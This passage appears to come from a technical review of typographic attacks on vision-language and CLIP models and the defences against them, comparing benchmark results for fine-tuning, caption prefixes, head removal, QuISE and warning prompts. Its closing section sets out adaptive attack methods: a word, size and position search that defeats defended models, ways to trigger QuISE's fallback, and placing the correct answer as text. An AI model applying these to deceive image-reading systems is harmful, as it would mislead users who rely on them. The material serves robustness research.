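In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) test how well models read text and how well they ignore it, using the same photographs for both. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, takes its photographs from TextVQA, which drew them from a larger collection that also lists the objects in each one. Each of the 3,166 test photographs therefore has one question about an object and one about the text. The model answers each question twice, once with the original photograph and once with misleading text added.

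The object question has four options, and the added word names one of the wrong ones. In a hard attack, the word is closely related to the right answer, such as "fire hydrant" for a traffic sign. In an easy attack, it comes from a distant category. For the text question, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "300" when the signs read 617 and 619. The researchers place this answer where it doesn't cover or crowd the text needed for the right answer. The model being tested then has to read the original text and ignore the added text.

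Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model on 16,000 examples from a separate set of photographs. They trained one version only on object questions about attacked images, so it could learn to ignore all text. They trained the other on equal numbers of object and text questions, also about attacked images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the attack levels.

| Model and training | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
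|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, original | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, ignore text | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, read or ignore | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ignore text | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, read or ignore | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, original | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
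| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, ignore text | 98.1 | 98.8 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, read or ignore | 97.6 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 81.7 |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated errors on questions about objects in images with misleading text, but only the mixed training preserved the model's ability to read text. The two would have scored about equally on an evaluation that asked only about objects.

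The models trained to ignore text may not have lost the ability to read it. In one example, the researchers added the word "Dell" to an image of a monitor labelled "iMac". When asked for the monitor's name, the original LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Dell", the version with mixed training answered "iMac", and the version trained to ignore text answered "computer monitor". That last version was trained only on object questions, so it may have learned to name an object whatever the question. Waseda and colleagues found that it still attended to both words, but they interpret its answer as a loss of reading ability. Asking it to transcribe the label would help distinguish these explanations. Fine-tuning can also change scores by teaching the expected answer format, which may be why Llama's reading score on clean images rose by almost 16 points.

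The object scores after training are suspiciously good. A model that ignored the added word would score the same with and without it. But after mixed training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 98.1% on clean photographs and 99.4% under hard attacks, so it made about two thirds fewer errors when the misleading word was present. Before training, scores were lowest under hard attacks (66.2%, against 76.8% under easy ones). After training, hard attacks were the least damaging type for five of the six models, and four of those five scored higher under hard attacks than on clean photographs.

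This is likely because the added word always names a wrong option, so a model can learn to treat the word as evidence against that option. Ruling it out helps most under a hard attack, where the word names the option most easily confused with the right answer. Familiarity with hard attacks may also contribute, since they were the only kind used in the mixed training.

The open-ended version of the object question has no options to cross out, and scores on attacked photographs stayed below those on clean ones. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on attacked photographs from 29.4 to 52.8, compared with 60.0 on clean photographs. The scoring deducts credit when an answer resembles the added word, so it can penalise a correct answer that is closely related to that word. Still, the gain is large even without options, so crossing them out can't explain the whole effect of training.

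### Changing the captions

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, describe a way to protect a contrastive model's object recognition without changing its image encoder. They train one extra token and insert it into the caption before the category name. "A photo of a clock" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] clock", where the prefix is a learned vector rather than a word. One part of the training loss rewards choosing the right category for images with misleading words, and another keeps the prefixed names close in meaning to the originals.

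The image vector stays exactly as it was, including everything it holds about the note. The prefix can help only by changing which caption vector lies closest, and a small change can be enough. Take the invented similarities used earlier for the clock, 0.25 for the "taxi" caption and 0.23 for "clock", with a scale of 100. Suppose 0.05 of the "taxi" similarity comes from matching letters and the prefix halves this. The similarity falls to 0.225, and the probability of "taxi" drops from 88% to

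1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38%.

Unlike head removal, this design lets users get the original model back by leaving out the prefix when they want CLIP to read text. But they have to know in advance whether the task requires reading.

Unmodified CLIP scored 34.6% on Azuma and Matsui's synthetic attacks and 46.8% on real ones. Putting the prefix at the start of the caption raised these scores to 44.1% and 63.1%, but lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 61.6% to 60.5%. With the prefix at the end, CLIP scored only 37.8% and 55.7% on the attacks.

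Hufe and colleagues compared the prefix with head removal on CLIP's ViT-L. They trained the prefix on ImageNet-100 photographs with added words.

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, attacked | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Materzyńska's photographs, attacked | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT, attacked | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
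| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft types, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither method is better on every dataset. The prefix's 22-point lead on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs is far too large to be sampling error, even with only 180 images. But the photographs have little variety, so the lead may reflect that particular set more than misleading text in general. The gain on clean ImageNet-100 probably comes from training on the same categories, and it doesn't carry over to aircraft, where the prefix lowered the score by 3.5 points.

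The prefix's lead on that set also disappears in larger models. In their paper on training-free concept localization, Liu and colleagues trained the prefix for five sizes of CLIP. On Materzyńska's photographs, it added 32 points for ViT-B but less than two for each of the two largest models. The gains on RTA-100 were steadier, between 7 and 10 points. The prefix averaged 63.6% on RTA-100 across the five models, compared with 67.0% for *Dyslexify*'s heads and 71.7% for the heads Liu and colleagues selected. All three methods lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 by at most half a point on average.

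The methods differ far more in preparation time than in clean accuracy. For ViT-L, training the prefix and running *Dyslexify*'s search each took about six and a half hours on one GPU when both used the full training set. Liu and colleagues found their attention heads in 14 seconds, using 1,280 images.

### Why a repaired encoder may not repair the VLM

These defenses don't transfer automatically to a generative VLM. The prefix needs a list of category names and a text encoder to process them, and a generative VLM usually has neither. Removing heads from the class token fails because the language model usually receives the patch tokens, which *Dyslexify* doesn't change. The patches showing the note still encode "taxi" when they reach the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give LLaVA as an example.

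Liu and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero for every patch token. To select the heads, they needed a substitute for the class token, which many VLMs don't have. They used the patch in the top left corner, reasoning that vision transformers sometimes reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. This is a plausible guess, but the corner patch may not store that information in every encoder.

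They tested seven models on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

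These gains are small, although the abstract calls them substantial. Waseda and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B answers about 96% of the same object questions correctly on clean photographs, so the change recovered roughly 6% of the accuracy lost to the attack. It had little effect on clean images (between −0.3 and +0.6 points), but the object questions don't measure its effect on reading. In contrastive models, suppressing heads found by the same method raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points.

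The corner patch may have led to the wrong heads. It may also be that the heads that carry a word into the summary aren't needed to keep the word where it already is. A patch on the note contains the word's strokes from the start, and zeroing a few late heads doesn't erase them. Or the problem may come after the encoder, in how much the language model relies on a legible word relative to the scene.

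Waseda and colleagues' training experiments favour this last explanation. They repeated the mixed training while updating only one part of the model. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, training only the vision encoder raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 73.7% to 83.8% but lowered clean reading accuracy from 49.5% to 41.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it left reading accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered accuracy on attacked object questions, from 65.9% to 62.3%. Training only the language model raised both models to about 98% on attacked object questions and kept reading accuracy within 1.5 percentage points of its original level.

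They conclude that deciding when to use text depends on the language model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the encoder in these models never receives the question, so it produces the same image tokens whether the user wants the object named or the sign read. It can therefore suppress text for both tasks or for neither. Ruling out the written option would also require the language model, because only the language model receives the options.

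The 2026 work on encoders confirms that text-reading heads matter a great deal for CLIP's summary of an image but, at least when selected this way, very little for a generative VLM's answers, so it doesn't solve the problem. Removing text directions inside the language model, as Steinberg and Gal did, has a much larger effect, but it also removes the model's ability to read text in the image, whatever the question.

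### Editing the text and asking again

Companies that use a closed model can't remove its attention heads or retrain it, but they can change the image before the model receives it. The simplest way is to find the text and blur it. In Hufe and colleagues' tests, this protected all five CLIP models better than removing heads did, and it changed accuracy on clean photographs by at most 0.3 points. Blurring is unsuitable when the user wants the model to read the text.

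Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, replace the text instead of hiding it, and check whether the answer depended on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The VLM lists the text it can read in the picture, and an OCR tool locates it.
2. The VLM picks the pieces of text that might influence its answer to the question.
3. For each piece, it approves two replacement words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
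4. Editing software produces two new images, one with each set of replacements.
5. The VLM answers the question for both. If the two answers are valid and identical, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original image.

For the clock, the software might replace "taxi" with "theory" in one copy and "method" in the other. If asked what the object is, the model should answer "clock" for both copies, and QuISE uses that answer. If asked what the note says, the model should answer "theory" for one copy and "method" for the other. Because these answers differ, QuISE uses the model's answer for the original image, "taxi". QuISE doesn't need to determine whether an image contains an attack.

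Lu and colleagues chose replacement over other edits after testing two open models on 600 attacked images. Accuracy was 57.1% with the misleading text intact, 64.6% after changes to its appearance and 86.6% after changes that altered or removed its meaning, compared with 88.9% on clean images. The appearance changes were mild, such as a six-degree rotation or a partial blur, and were meant to leave the words readable, so the comparison shows only that a legible word keeps most of its influence when it looks slightly different.

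The main experiments used three sets of attacks: SCAM; SceneTAP, a scene-coherent set in which a planner chooses the words and where they go; and a set here called SELF, in which a VLM writes misleading text for each picture. The table compares QuISE with a prompt that asks the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering.

| Model | SCAM handwriting: none | Prompt | QuISE | SELF: none | Prompt | QuISE |
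|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 86.9% | 98.7% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 89.4% | 95.6% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 76.7% |

QuISE corrected 68–75% of the errors the attacks caused. It turned only 0.5–1.1% of correct answers on attacked images into wrong ones, a percentage Lu and colleagues call the harm rate. More than half of the 8,558 attacked images come from SELF, so the overall figures mostly reflect that set. On handwritten notes, GPT-4.1 mini had almost no room to improve.

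The harm rate doesn't capture the main drawback, which affects people who want the model to read text. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80.5% of its original score on 1,000 clean questions about text in photographs. QuISE discards the right answer if two edited images lead to the same wrong one. This seems especially likely when a question has few possible answers. For example, if each edited image replaces the word "open" on a shop's sign with a different irrelevant word, a model asked whether the shop is open might say no both times.

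Requiring the two edits to agree still prevents much of the loss in reading ability. With a single edited image and no check, the model kept only 40.5% of its reading score. Requiring three edited images to agree raised that to 83.2%, but slightly lowered the share of attacks corrected, from 73.9% to 72.4%. On ordinary recognition tasks that need no text, QuISE never turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 9,006 predictions. Processing a picture that gets edited takes at least six queries to the VLM, plus three additional programs to find, erase and redraw the text.

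The mixed training on RIO-Bench seems to preserve reading better, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 84.3 of its 84.6 reading points. But the two methods were tested against different attacks, and the training requires access to the weights. For a closed model, QuISE has the best published balance among the methods compared here, although losing a fifth of the reading score would be hard to accept in a product that handles documents.

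### Giving the encoder the question

An obvious remedy is to give the encoder the question, so that its use of text in the image can depend on what is asked. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) did this with SigLIP in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*. They turn an instruction into a vector with SigLIP's text encoder, project it to the width of the patch tokens and feed it into the vision transformer alongside them. The instruction can then affect what information the attention heads collect, so the same picture gives different summaries for different instructions.

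Its training data consists of about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer. The images are ImageNet photographs, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the questions and answers. Training moves the instructed image vector towards the vector of the right answer and away from others. This is in effect a direct attempt to remove the task bias of contrastive encoders.

In one example, the researchers used an apple with an "iPod" label, like the one that fooled CLIP in 2021. Attention from the instruction concentrated on the label when the instruction was about the text, and on the apple when it was about the fruit. But on ImageNet photographs with the wrong category name in the middle, the instructed version scored 51.5% when told to ignore text and name the object, only slightly above the original SigLIP 2's 48.3%.

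Telling the model to identify the written word had a far bigger effect, raising its accuracy at that task from 10.5% to 39.0% on similar images. The imbalance may be partly because the new training weakened ordinary classification. On clean ImageNet photographs, a SigLIP model trained to follow instructions scored 49.3% without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object," the best instruction found by an automated search. That 19-point gain is several times the gain from telling the model to ignore text. A fair measure of protection would use the best wording for both clean and attacked photographs and report the difference in accuracy.

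Mao and colleagues use their encoder without a language model. Connecting it to one would test whether image tokens made for a particular question can contain less information about an irrelevant word. This would address the weakness of encoder repairs most directly, because the encoding of each patch would change with the question.

### What a warning achieves

Prompts are the easiest defence to apply, but their results are erratic. Waseda and colleagues tested the prompt from Cheng and colleagues, which tells a model to describe the picture in detail and then answer from that description. The wording that Waseda and colleagues reproduce directs the model only to colours, shapes, composition and other visual details. It never mentions text, although they say it tells the model to ignore text.

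On attacked object questions, this prompt raised accuracy from 65.9% to 76.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 59.2% to 73.8% in Llama 3.2 Vision, but lowered it from 72.4% to 64.0% in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. It also lowered clean reading scores by about 12 or 13 points in the two Qwen models, though Llama's rose by 4.5. The reading losses are partly an artefact of the test, because a sensible user who wanted a label read wouldn't tell the model to concentrate on shapes and colours. But a company that puts one fixed prompt in front of every question would see those losses. The two-stage answer also takes about twice as long.

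The inspection prompt in Lu and colleagues' comparison is closer to a real warning, since it asks directly about suspicious text. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's score on SCAM's handwriting by 10.8 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-8B's by 6.0. Across all the attacks, it turned 2.3% to 13.0% of correct answers into wrong ones. It helped little on SELF, where the misleading text fits the picture and the question, and it made GPT-4.1 mini slightly worse there. Such a warning can help only if the model recognises the text as suspicious and can find the right answer elsewhere. The warning in Li and colleagues' location test failed on the second condition, because the model reported more conflicts but its guesses were no better.

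### Attackers who know the defence

Every result above comes from misleading text chosen without testing it against the defended model. A real attacker can study the defence, try different words and keep the ones that work. Researchers who study adversarial examples call this an adaptive attack and treat it as the standard test, because many defences that stop existing attacks fail against new ones designed to beat them.

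Hufe and colleagues acknowledge the standard but argue that it isn't feasible in their case. They write that typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable", so an attacker can't optimise one directly against *Dyslexify*. This is true of the choice of word, since one can't take the derivative of a model's output with respect to the choice between "taxi" and "train". But the colour and opacity of the letters vary continuously, and gradients can pass through the pixels to them.

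The conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because an attacker can search without gradients. *Dyslexify* itself selects heads this way, by removing one at a time and keeping the change if accuracy improves. An attacker could do the same with words:

- write a candidate word on the photograph
- run the defended model and record the probability of the right answer
- keep the word, size, colour and position that lower it most

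Trying 1,000 words on one photograph, in nine positions and five sizes, takes 45,000 runs. Liu and colleagues analysed 1,280 images with ViT-B in 7.5 seconds on one GPU, and at that speed the search would take less than five minutes. Burbano and colleagues' automated search for misleading road signs worked against GPT-4o, even though they couldn't access its weights. Anthropic already tests its models with an attacker that adjusts to their responses.

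An attacker who tries several words on each photograph could undo much of the reported protection. After Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads in ViT-H, the model still misclassified 14.4% of the images in RTA-100 as the written word. If each new word had an independent 14.4% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed for 79% of photographs (1 − 0.856^10). The true figure would be lower, since the model would probably classify some photographs correctly with almost any word added, but testing only one fixed word per photograph clearly underestimates what an attacker can do.

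Some evidence suggests that the choice of attack matters. Lu and colleagues tested *Dyslexify* on the harder sets with a ViT-B model. After head removal, accuracy was 89.0% on SCAM's handwriting, 57.2% on SELF and 55.2% on SceneTAP. However, the sets also differ in how hard their questions are. SELF and SceneTAP are stronger attacks, but they are not adaptive, because nobody designed them to defeat this defence.

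An adaptive attack would depend on the defense. Against head removal, the attacker could search for lettering that reaches the class token through the remaining heads. Those heads still let ViT-H match about half of the words in a reading test. Against Defense-Prefix, the attacker would run the search with the prefixed captions.

QuISE has a more specific weakness in its fallback. Whenever a step fails or the answers for the two edited images differ, it returns the answer for the original, attacked image. An attacker could therefore succeed just by triggering the fallback, either with lettering that the VLM can read but the OCR tool can't locate, or with a second piece of text that makes the two answers differ.

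The first thing to try on models with the mixed RIO-Bench training is text that names the right answer. If these models have learned that an answer option written in the image is always wrong, an attacker could put a note reading "clock" beside a clock, and the model might rule out the right answer.
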